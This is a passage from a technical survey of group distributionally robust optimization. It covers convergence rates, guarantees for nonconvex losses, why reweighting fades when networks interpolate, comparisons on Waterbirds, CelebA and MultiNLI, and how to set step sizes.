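Reducing the noise can restore the faster rate. On a fixed dataset with m groups averaging n examples each, the variance-reduction method in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* reaches an error of ε with computation of order m√(n ln m)/ε, compared with m ln m/ε² for ordinary sampling. With 4 groups of 10,000 examples and ε = 0.001, these come to about 0.5 million and 5.5 million, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.1, ordinary sampling takes less computation.

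Noise weakens last-iterate guarantees even more. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert an algorithm whose averages converge into one whose last iterate does. Each player plays the running average of the underlying algorithm's choices. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover the payoffs the underlying algorithm would have faced by subtracting (t − 1) times the previous payoffs from t times the current ones. When payoffs are noisy, this subtraction magnifies the errors by a factor of about t. The subtraction also fails when losses are nonlinear in θ, so the method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary group DRO.

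The table uses the rates that Cai and colleagues prove or report for matrix games. The round counts leave out constants, logarithms and the number of options.

| Feedback | Error of the last iterate | Rounds for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payoffs of all options | 1/T | 10 |
| Only the chosen option's payoff (bandit) | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 |
| Noisy payoffs of all options | T^(−1/7) | 10 million |

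The bandit and noisy rows are upper bounds for different algorithms, so their order doesn't mean that bandit feedback is easier. At the usual 1/√T rate, averages would take 100 rounds. The theory specific to group DRO still relies on averages. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, from January 2026, proves its guarantee for time averages under a convexity assumption that language models don't satisfy.

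These slow rates matter less to someone who needs only one final model. The results of Cai and colleagues hold in every round, which is useful when players have to act throughout. They note that if only round T counts, an algorithm can run for T − 1 rounds and then output the average.

### Substitutes for the average

Wei and colleagues remark that averaging large neural networks is usually prohibitive. Memory isn't the main obstacle, since a running mean requires only one extra copy of the parameters:

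θ̄_t = θ̄_{t−1} + (θ_t − θ̄_{t−1}) / t.

The lack of convexity discussed earlier is a problem for averaging models. A common compromise is to average only models from late in training, which are more likely to be similar, or to keep an exponential moving average that favors recent models.

If the iterates cycle, the averaging window has to cover whole cycles. In the linear example with alternating updates and a = b = 0.5, a cycle takes about 12 rounds. For small step sizes, a cycle in this example takes about 2π/√(ab) rounds. The mean of θ over the first 12 models, including the starting one, is −0.009. Over the six models from rounds 3 to 8, it is −0.14, which is not much better than the worst single model. In real training, a plot of the group weights can show whether they oscillate and how long the window needs to be.

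Checkpoint selection avoids averaging. The developer saves models during training, measures each group's loss on validation data, and keeps the model with the lowest worst-group loss. This works for any kind of model, but it needs group labels in the validation set. Theory gives some reason to expect that a good checkpoint exists. For games with two options per player and an interior solution, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the best iterate of the optimistic multiplicative update over T steps has an error of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, even though the last iterate may have a large error.

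There may be no good checkpoint to select. In the earlier example where θ could only be −1 or 1, no single model came close to the random mixture. With several parameters, the models can also circle the solution without ever passing close to it, in which case averaging them could help but selecting one couldn't.

Choosing a checkpoint by its worst-group validation loss is also less reliable when the smallest group has few validation examples. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that a developer compares 100 checkpoints on 4 groups with n validation examples each. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% probability all 400 estimates are within √(9.7/(2n)) of the true losses. This margin is 0.022 with 10,000 examples per group and 0.22 with 100, and the chosen checkpoint's true worst-group loss can exceed the best checkpoint's by up to twice the margin. The chosen checkpoint's validation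 loss also tends to be lower than its true loss, because the developer chose it for being low. Estimating its worst-group loss without this selection bias requires separate test data.

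## What can be guaranteed when the loss is not convex?

Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the losses are convex, the minimax model minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. The weights at a saddle point have this property by definition. Other models may minimize the same weighted loss too. With the linear losses −θ and θ from the last section, the right weights are 1/2 each, but the weighted loss is then zero for every θ, so every θ minimizes it.

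Without convexity, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, each with its own loss curve, and θ between 0 and 1. The minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimizing any weighted loss leads to a worst loss of 1. These formulas reproduce their numbers:

L_1(θ) = 1.4θ − 0.4θ² and L_2(θ) = 1.4(1 − θ) − 0.4(1 − θ)².

Both curves are concave, so every weighted average of them is also concave and has its minimum at an end of the interval, θ = 0 or θ = 1. With equal weights, the minimax model θ = 1/2 is the worst choice, with a weighted loss of 0.6 compared with 0.5 at either end.

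| Choice | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| θ = 0 or θ = 1, by coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each model can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two group losses. Points with the same weighted loss lie on a straight line, so minimizing the weighted loss means sliding that line towards the origin until it last touches the set of models. The last contact is never at (0.6, 0.6), because that point lies in a dent in the set's boundary, above the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Points with the same worst-group loss lie on two sides of a square, and as the square shrinks towards the origin, its corner can last touch the set at (0.6, 0.6).

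Such dents can't occur when the losses are convex. By Jensen's inequality, a weighted average of two models' parameters has a loss on each group no higher than the same weighted average of the two models' losses on that group.

A randomized mixture of models has the same effect whether or not the loss is convex, because its expected losses are the average of its members' losses. The coin flip in the table has expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), which beats every individual model and also minimizes the equally weighted loss. The theorem therefore holds again if the learner can choose mixtures.

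### Mixtures from an imperfect trainer

The earlier guarantee for mixtures assumed that the learner could retrain almost perfectly in every round. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) had already used online learning to solve worst-case problems by repeatedly calling a solver for the ordinary problem. The number of calls grows like one over the square of the target accuracy. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) allows the solver to be imperfect.

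Suppose that for any group weights, the trainer returns a model whose weighted loss is at most α times the lowest achievable one. If the weight player runs Hedge on losses between 0 and 1, the mixture of all T models has a worst-group expected loss of at most

αv + √(2 ln m / T),

where v is again the lowest worst-group loss of any single model. The proof changes one step of the two-regret argument. In each round the learner pays at most α times the minimum weighted loss, and that minimum is at most v. The weight player's regret accounts for the rest. (The sharper Hedge bound from earlier halves the second term, to about 0.12 for 4 groups and 50 rounds.) The same argument works with the best mixture's worst-group loss in place of v, which in the example is 0.5 instead of 0.6.

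A multiplicative guarantee requires the trainer to reach a weighted loss of exactly 0 whenever the minimum is 0. This happens when one group has all the weight and some model fits that group perfectly. Chen and colleagues note that their results extend to an additive error, which avoids this requirement.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can verify α for a neural network. Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2018) object in *Non-Convex Min-Max Optimization* that the assumption of near-optimal training fails when the training problem isn't convex. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for network training and assume one.

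They also prove that the mixture is necessary in general. Even with a perfect solver for every weighted problem, finding a single solution close to the best one can be NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of choosing k disjoint sets from a collection. Each element becomes a group, whose loss is below 3/m if at most one chosen set contains the element and at least 4/m if two do. The construction also includes easy solutions that put a loss of 1 on a single group and 0 on all the others. For any weights, the easy solution that puts its loss on the least-weighted group is a best response, so the solver can answer every weighted problem perfectly without solving the disjoint-sets problem.

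In their main test, Chen and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, with four kinds of image corruption as the groups. Adaptive weights gave a much lower worst-group loss than equal weights. After 50 rounds, a network drawn at random from the mixture had an expected worst-group loss of 1.25 to 1.31, depending on the set of corruptions. Averaging the 50 networks' predictions lowered it to between 0.19 and 0.34. Cross-entropy is convex in the prediction, so the theory guarantees that averaging won't raise this loss, but not that it will lower it. Ensembles often beat their members, so this drop is weaker evidence for the multiplicative update than the comparison with equal weights.

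### Stationary points for a single model

Training 50 large networks is rarely practical, so theorists have also studied single models trained by small steps. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, so they look for a stationary point, where no small change in θ gives a first-order improvement.

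The usual test is that the gradient has length at most ε, but the worst-group loss has kinks where the worst group changes. For |θ|, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution, so even a point a millionth away would fail. Rafique and colleagues and Lin and colleagues therefore apply the test to a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope. Write Φ(θ) for the worst-group loss and L for a limit on how fast the objective's gradients change. Lin and colleagues use the envelope

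min over w of [Φ(w) + L|w − θ|²].

If the gradient of the Moreau envelope of the worst-group loss has length at most ε at θ, then there is a point within ε/(2L) of θ where some weighted average of the gradients of the groups tied for the highest loss also has length at most ε. From that point, no small step can lower the losses of all those groups by much.

Lin and colleagues analyze gradient steps on θ combined with additive, projected steps on q. With equal step sizes, the players can cycle or diverge, as they can in some convex games. To avoid this, they use two time scales, with a much smaller step size for the model than for the weights. The best weights change as the model changes, so q can stay close to them only if the model changes slowly.

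Rafique and colleagues use nested loops instead. Adding a quadratic term centred on the current model makes the problem convex if the losses don't curve downward too sharply. The algorithm solves this easier problem approximately, moves the centre to the solution and repeats. For ε = 0.1, the numbers of gradient evaluations are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
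|---|---|---|
| Two time scales (Lin and colleagues) | 1 million | 100 million |
| Nested loops (Rafique and colleagues) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Two time scales, with a penalty on q | 10,000 | 10 million |

The objective in the last row subtracts a penalty of (μ/2) times the squared distance between q and equal weights, with μ = 0.1 and L = 1. The penalty makes the objective curve downward in q and changes it by less than 0.05. The rates are then κ²/ε² and κ³/ε⁴, where κ = L/μ, so a weaker penalty approximates the worst-group loss better but requires more computation.

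In the two-curve example, θ = 1/2 is the only stationary point of the worst-group loss, so this kind of guarantee is better than any possible with fixed weights. In general, though, a stationary point can be a poor local minimum, or not a minimum at all. For example, if a model is a single ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, θ · x), and θ · x is negative for every input x, the output is always 0. Small changes to θ don't change the output, so all the gradients are zero and the model is stationary however large its losses are. The theorem of Lin and colleagues also applies to a model drawn at random from the run, not to the last one.

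### Uncertainty inside each group

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, adapt this theory to the multiplicative update and to a harder problem. Their method guards against shifts within each group as well as changes in the mixture of groups. Each round has three steps:

1. Shift every training example by gradient ascent to raise its loss, minus a penalty of γ times the cost of moving it.
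2. Compute the group losses on the shifted examples and update q multiplicatively.
3. Take a gradient step on θ with the new weights.

The theorem sets η_q = 1/L and η_θ to the smaller of ε²/(16LG²) and ε⁴/(4096L³G²D), where G is an upper bound on the length of the gradients and D is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between weight vectors. With L = G = D = 1 and ε = 0.1, η_θ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or 41 million times smaller than η_q. Since no gradient is longer than 1, moving θ by a distance of 1 takes at least 41 million rounds.

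The theorem also requires every group weight to stay above a fixed δ, in which case D = ln(1/δ). Multiplicative weights stay positive, but they can become arbitrarily small. In the two-curve example, if θ starts at 0.8 with equal weights, and η_θ is small and much smaller than η_q, θ swings to about 0.14, back to 0.94, and then to 0. Lowering η_θ doesn't help, because the weight of the higher-loss group then has more time to grow relative to the other's. With η_θ = 0.0001 and η_q = 0.5, the lower-loss group's weight falls below 10⁻²⁰⁰ on the first swing.

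The additive step of Lin and colleagues avoids this because its projection discards any excess above a weight of 1. With the same step sizes, θ ends up within about 0.01 of 1/2, and its swings are proportional to √(η_θ/η_q). For the multiplicative update, a minimum weight would provide the missing bound but would slightly change the objective.

Konti and colleagues tested the method with a small neural network on the census income task that Soma and colleagues had used, but with six groups that combined race and income. The training data had equal shares of each education level, while the test data kept the natural shares. Worst-group accuracy over ten runs averaged 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. The reported spreads were 4 points for group DRO and 6 points for the new method. In further tests with varying education levels, the new method reached 60–63% and group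 DRO about 40–45%.

These results provide little evidence about the theorem. Both step sizes were 0.1, and training lasted 200 rounds. The theorem also requires γ to exceed the rate at which the loss's gradient changes with the inputs, but the best run used γ = 0.0001. With such a weak penalty, the limit of 100 ascent steps probably did more than γ to keep the shifted examples near the originals. Konti and colleagues also chose γ, which ordinary group DRO doesn't have, by comparing performance across 11 values.

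### A guarantee for one neuron

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains a guarantee on the losses themselves by restricting the model to a single neuron, which predicts σ(θ · x) for a known activation function σ such as the ReLU. Training uses the squared error, and the labels may contain arbitrary errors. Earlier research had shown that stationary points can be useless for this model even with only one group.

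Let θ* be the neuron with the lowest worst-group loss, v. With no penalty on the weights, the algorithm's last iterate has a loss of at most Cv + ε under the worst weights for θ*, where C doesn't depend on the number of groups or inputs. The last step of the proof works for each group separately, so the same bound applies to the worst-group loss. With d inputs, the algorithm needs on the order of md/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on m and ε is the same as in the convex case.

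Efficient algorithms can't avoid a factor C above 1, because known hardness results rule out reaching v + ε in polynomial time, even for one group with Gaussian inputs. The theorem also assumes that extreme input values are rare and that, in every group, the inputs that clearly activate any given neuron vary in all directions. The proven constant is enormous, with the printed formulas giving C ≈ 10¹² when all the problem's parameters are set to 1. Cao and colleagues didn't try to optimize it, so the result establishes that an efficient algorithm exists but doesn't predict its accuracy.

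The proof depends on two changes to ordinary descent-ascent. One is to replace the activation's slope in the gradient with its largest possible value, which for a ReLU gives 2(max(0, θ · x) − y)x, where y is the label. This is usually nonzero even when the unit is inactive, so the unit can become active again.

The other change is dual extrapolation, in which the model trains on a forecast of the weights. With constant step sizes, a round works like this:

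1. Extend the latest change in the weights to get 2q_t − q_{t−1}.
2. Update the model using these extrapolated weights.
3. Measure the new model's group losses and update q_t multiplicatively.

With extrapolation, if group 1's weight has just risen from 0.5 to 0.6, the model trains as if it were 0.7. In the earlier example with losses −θ and θ, alternating updates without extrapolation circled the saddle point forever. Near the saddle point, extrapolation multiplies the distance to it by √(1 − η_θη_q) each round, measured on suitably scaled axes.

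Extrapolated weights can be negative. If group 2's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.1, its extrapolated weight is −0.3, so raising that group's loss lowers the objective in the model step. A weighted sum with a negative weight may not be convex even if every loss is, so the proof replaces each group's loss with a linear lower bound before extrapolating. Extrapolating the weights takes less memory than extrapolating the model, because the algorithm only has to store an extra vector of m weights instead of another copy of the model's parameters.

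Cao and colleagues also tried the weight update on a language model, far outside the theorem's assumptions. They continued pretraining Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B on text from six domains. The baseline was the model's original method for adjusting the domain mix during training, which also uses an exponential update. Their version added extrapolation and a penalty for moving away from equal weights, and kept the other training settings the same.

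After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87% with the new update and 48.91% with the baseline. The new update did better on six tasks and worse on four. About two thirds of the average gain comes from one reading-comprehension task, BoolQ, where accuracy was 63.64% with the new update and 56.39% with the baseline. Without BoolQ, the average gain is about 0.34 points. Cao and colleagues present the test as a preliminary illustration. They report average accuracy across tasks instead of the loss on the worst domain, which group DRO is meant to reduce.

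## Why can reweighting fail when a network fits all its training data?

Finding a model with a low worst-group training loss can be hard, but large networks often do it easily by fitting every training example, a regime known as interpolation. They can still do badly on new data from some of the groups.

Group weights stop mattering once a network fits all its training data. If two groups have losses of 0.002 and 0.001 and η_q = 0.1, a round changes the ratio of their weights by only a hundredth of a percent. Larger changes wouldn't help much either. Losses can't be negative, so a model with zero loss on every group minimizes the weighted loss for every q. ERM, inverse-size weighting and group DRO then all have the same minimizers, and the training losses are no basis for choosing among them.

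### Three datasets with a shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on three classification tasks. In each, an input attribute goes with the label in most training examples, so a model can use it as a shortcut. Each combination of label and attribute is a group.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
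| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | negation in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation |

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" and "nobody" are much more common in contradictions. The models were ResNet-50, a standard image network, and BERT, a language model, both pretrained on other data.

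The table gives accuracy (%) on the worst test group. Training "to convergence" meant 300 passes through the data for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| To convergence | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
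| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

At convergence, every model correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO therefore had almost no training error left to reduce, and on CelebA its worst-group test accuracy was the same as ERM's.

An ℓ2 penalty adds λ|θ|² to the loss, which discourages large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ for ResNet-50 from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Larger penalties didn't help for BERT. With early stopping, they trained for one pass over the image datasets and three over MultiNLI.

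Regularization alone doesn't help the worst group, and it made ERM much less accurate on that group in both image datasets. A regularized model can no longer fit every training example, and ERM sacrifices accuracy on the rare group. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM correctly classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training examples, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. The penalty therefore restores the trade-off between groups that the weights are meant to control. It also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's good training result carries over to new photographs. Average accuracy fell by about two points.

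The Waterbirds result doesn't quite fit this account. Group DRO was 17 points ahead there even at convergence, when both models fitted the training set perfectly. That gap is far larger than the sampling error of one or two points that Sagawa and colleagues report for this dataset in a later comparison. The two methods share the same minimizers, but in a deep network the group weights used during training may affect which minimizer it reaches.

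### Allowing for overfitting in small groups

Small groups tend to overfit more. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training. For the largest group the drop was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed a group adjustment, which changes the objective to

minimize over θ: max over i of [L_i(θ) + C/√n_i],

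where n_i is the number of training examples in group i and C is a constant to tune.

The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest, which has 3,498 examples, so when the adjusted losses are equal, the small group's actual loss is 0.23 lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C = 4 overcompensated and hurt the larger groups. On CelebA, where the gaps between training and test accuracy varied less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

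The adjustment adds constants to the losses, which would change nothing in ERM, so it works only through the group weights. It also can't help a model that interpolates the training data. If every loss were zero, the adjustment would keep moving weight to the smallest group, but that group's gradient would be zero too.

In the comparison with fixed inverse-size weights, each method's penalty and stopping time were chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. Fixed weights did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, as the first section explained. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for fixed weights and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. So on the image datasets, most of the gain over ERM came from combining regularization with reweighting of any kind. Adapting the weights added three to six points, and part of that may come from the group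 adjustment, which only group DRO could use.

Training can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups aren't exactly right. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

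### Weights that fade during training

Researchers first noticed this weakness with fixed weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 different class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. By then, changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their starting point.

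The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the models with extreme weights needed over 100 passes through the data to settle, and practitioners usually stop after three or four. The weights may therefore still have an effect in ordinary fine-tuning, though its size depends on when training stops. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an ℓ2 penalty preserved some of the effect, but dropout, another common regularizer, did not.

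A small example shows why weights fade. Suppose that two training examples from different classes lie two units apart on a line, and that a classifier puts its boundary between them, at distances d_1 and d_2. Let R be the steepness of the classifier's output, and let the loss of an example at distance d be exp(−Rd), which is close to the logistic loss for confident predictions. If example 1 has a weight of 256, the best boundary minimizes 256 exp(−R d_1) + exp(−R d_2), which gives

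d_1 − d_2 = (ln 256) / R.

At R = 10 the distances are 1.28 and 0.72, so the weight has pushed the boundary away from example 1. At R = 100 they are 1.03 and 0.97. A steeper classifier always has a lower loss here, so training keeps raising R, and the boundary drifts back to the midpoint.

The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss leads a linear classifier to this boundary whatever the weights, provided some linear boundary separates the classes. This is easy to see for whole-number weights, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of an example don't change which boundary is farthest from the data.

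### Why adaptive weights can end in the same place

Results for fixed weights don't necessarily apply to group DRO, because its weights change during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the example losses, including group DRO.

The argument is easiest to see with squared loss and a linear model that has more parameters than examples. Suppose the model has three parameters and there are two training examples, one from each group. The first has input (1, 1, 0) and target 1, and the second has input (0, 1, 1) and target −1. The parameters θ = (1 − s, s, −1 − s) fit both examples for any number s.

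1. The gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of its input. Whatever the weights are, every step therefore adds some multiple of (1, 1, 0) and some multiple of (0, 1, 1) to θ.
2. If training starts from zero, θ is always a sum of such multiples, which means that its middle entry equals the sum of the other two.
3. Only one of the perfect fits has this property, θ = (1, 0, −1). If the training loss goes to zero, this is where θ ends up.

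The weights change only the path that training takes to its endpoint. The endpoint does depend on the starting point, since training from (1, −1, 1) leads to (2, −1, 0) instead. Zhai and colleagues suggest better pretraining or more data as remedies because both can change the endpoint.

The general theorem assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, the step size is small, and each example's weight converges to a positive number, which guarantees that the training loss goes to zero. Convergence of the weights is plausible for group DRO with squared loss. The multiplicative update accumulates differences between group losses, and if the losses shrink geometrically, the accumulated differences stay finite and the weights converge. When Zhai and colleagues trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

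A matching result holds for linear classifiers with logistic loss, where the common endpoint is the maximum-margin direction. The assumption about the weights is less obvious here because logistic losses shrink only about as fast as 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so the accumulated differences might not stay finite.

Zhai and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks trained with squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted and ERM models become identical as the layers get wider. The proof covers networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models throughout training. Critics doubt that this kind of analysis transfers to ordinary networks, and the gap between group DRO and ERM on Waterbirds at convergence supports that doubt.

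The same theory explains why the ℓ2 penalty has to be strong. If a wide network's training loss falls below ε despite the penalty, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order √ε. A penalty therefore changes the predictions substantially only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. In the digit test, the three methods reached the same endpoint with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but different endpoints with a coefficient of 10.

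None of these theorems covers early stopping, which gave group DRO some of its best results. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this but note that, on benchmarks built from real applications, reweighting methods usually failed to beat ERM significantly even with early stopping.

### Losses that keep responding to the weights

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the model. A weight loses its effect because the logistic loss decays exponentially, so they replace the loss's tail with a power of the margin, such as 1/margin. In the example with two points on a line, the best boundary then minimizes 256/(R d_1) + 1/(R d_2), so d_1 is sixteen times d_2. The distances stay at 1.88 and 0.12 however steep the classifier becomes.

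The new loss can also provably lower the error on new data. The proof covers two clusters in a very high-dimensional space, with many more training examples from one than from the other. In this setting, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight on balanced test data. With the 1/margin tail, the error goes to zero as the sample grows if the weight on the rare class is close to the cube of the size ratio. For a ratio of 10, the weight is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points.

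However, a responsive loss does not help if the weights are wrong. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* (Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro, 2024) points out that the weight player usually updates on training losses, which are too low for the groups that the model has memorized. In the paper's method, bi-level group DRO, the weight player instead runs the multiplicative update on each group's error rate in held-out data, while the model still trains on the training set.

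They combine this with their own loss, TempLoss, which divides the margin of a confidently classified example by its group's weight. A heavily weighted group therefore needs a larger raw margin to reach the same loss. For linear classifiers on separable data, the minimum margin required of each group is proportional to its weight.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with only a small ℓ2 penalty, was as follows:

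| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 66.2 |
| Group DRO | 66.8 |
| Group DRO with a power-law tail | 63.7 |
| Bi-level group DRO | 83.5 |
| Bi-level group DRO with a power-law tail | 84.8 |
| Bi-level group DRO with TempLoss | 89.9 |

Changing only the loss didn't help, and most of the improvement came from using held-out errors. The best result is close to the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with strong regularization, so the main advantage is not having to tune the penalty or the stopping time. Waterbirds was also unusually favourable. On three of the four other datasets, using held-out errors added only one to four points to group DRO's worst-group accuracy, and TempLoss added less than one more. Results on the fourth, a small credit dataset, varied too much between runs to show whether either change helped. The method also needs group labels in the held-out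 data, and its guarantee weakens when the smallest group has few held-out examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to avoid interpolation is to keep a trained network's features and retrain only its final linear layer, usually on data the network hasn't seen. This layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often can't fit all the new examples, and the class or group weights still affect what it learns.

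The weight formula of Stromberg and colleagues from the first section was for this setting, but it applies only when the rare class has more than half as many examples as there are features. A layer with 2,000 features would need more than 1,000 rare examples. Below that number, the rare class does worse than the other class however much weight it gets, and the best weight is infinite.

This limit is exact only for squared loss and Gaussian classes, as the numbers of features and examples grow large. It may be less strict in practice, because trained networks use few of their features. Stromberg and colleagues found that three directions accounted for 99% of the variation in a CelebA network's features, and two did for a network trained on trucks and airplanes. If only those directions are counted, a handful of rare examples is enough. Even with 20 retraining images, their formula gave better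 worst-class accuracy on CelebA than the usual ratio of class sizes.

They also compared weighting with subsampling, which discards examples from the common class until the classes are the same size. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data, there are five examples per feature, and each class's mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between the two means, their formulas give an error of 5.5% for the best weighting and 9.1% for subsampling. Weighting has the lower error because it uses all the data.

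### Simply balancing the data

When a network fits all its training data, subsampling can work better than reweighting. Subsampling removes some of the examples that determine the maximum-margin boundary, so it changes the final model even without regularization. In Byrd and Lipton's cat and dog experiments, removing images of one class shifted the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't shift them back.

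Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether balancing could replace group DRO. They tried 50 random settings for each method, ran each setting five times, and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The task in the fourth dataset, CivilComments, is to classify whether an online comment is toxic. "Balanced sampling" draws examples from every group equally often, and "subsampling" cuts every group to the size of the smallest.

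| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The differences between the last three methods are within the noise, except on MultiNLI. Subsampling had the highest score on Waterbirds, even though it leaves only 224 training images there. Averaged over the datasets, a pass through the data was also about seven times faster with subsampling than with group DRO.

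The ERM row may be the most important. Idrissi and colleagues searched more settings than Sagawa and colleagues had, including the learning rate and batch size, and ERM's worst-group accuracy was 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, but barely changed on MultiNLI, from 11 points to 10. Much of the original advantage on images therefore seems to reflect how well each baseline was tuned.

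That tuning needs group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15 points for group DRO and 10 for subsampling, averaged over the datasets. With only weak regularization and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell about 10 points below its best result for group DRO but only 1.5 points for subsampling, much as the theory of interpolation predicts.

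Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is too weak to justify such a drastic correction. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes the shortcut by discarding 96% of the training data. Balanced sampling has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model sees only part of the large groups. Group DRO can raise the weight of the rare groups only as far as their losses require and keep learning from the rest of the data.

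## How should the step sizes be set, and what keeps the weights stable?

Adapting the weights in this way works only if η_q suits the size of the losses and the length of the run. The regret bounds from earlier sections come with recommended step sizes. For losses between 0 and M, they are:

| Step size | Formula | Value for m = 4, T = 10,000 and D = G = M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| η_q, all group losses observed | √(8 ln m / T) / M | 0.033 |
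| η_q, bandit feedback | √(ln m / (mT)) / M | 0.006 |
| η_θ | D / (G√T) | 0.01 |

η_q is smaller with bandit feedback because the update divides each observed loss by a probability, which makes individual changes larger. The constants also depend on the proof. Zhang and colleagues analyze both players together, and their formula for fully observed losses gives an η_q of 0.011 in this example, a third of the Hedge value.

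If T is unknown, both step sizes can shrink over time, with the current round t in place of T. But when η_q is proportional to 1/√t, a loss from round 100 counts ten times as much toward the weights as one from round 10,000, although the early model was worse. Soma and colleagues got their best results with a shrinking η_θ and a constant η_q. Even on convex problems, they searched over a 30-fold range of η_q, from about 0.00004 to 0.0012 for their census task (six groups and two million rounds).

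### From formulas to minibatches

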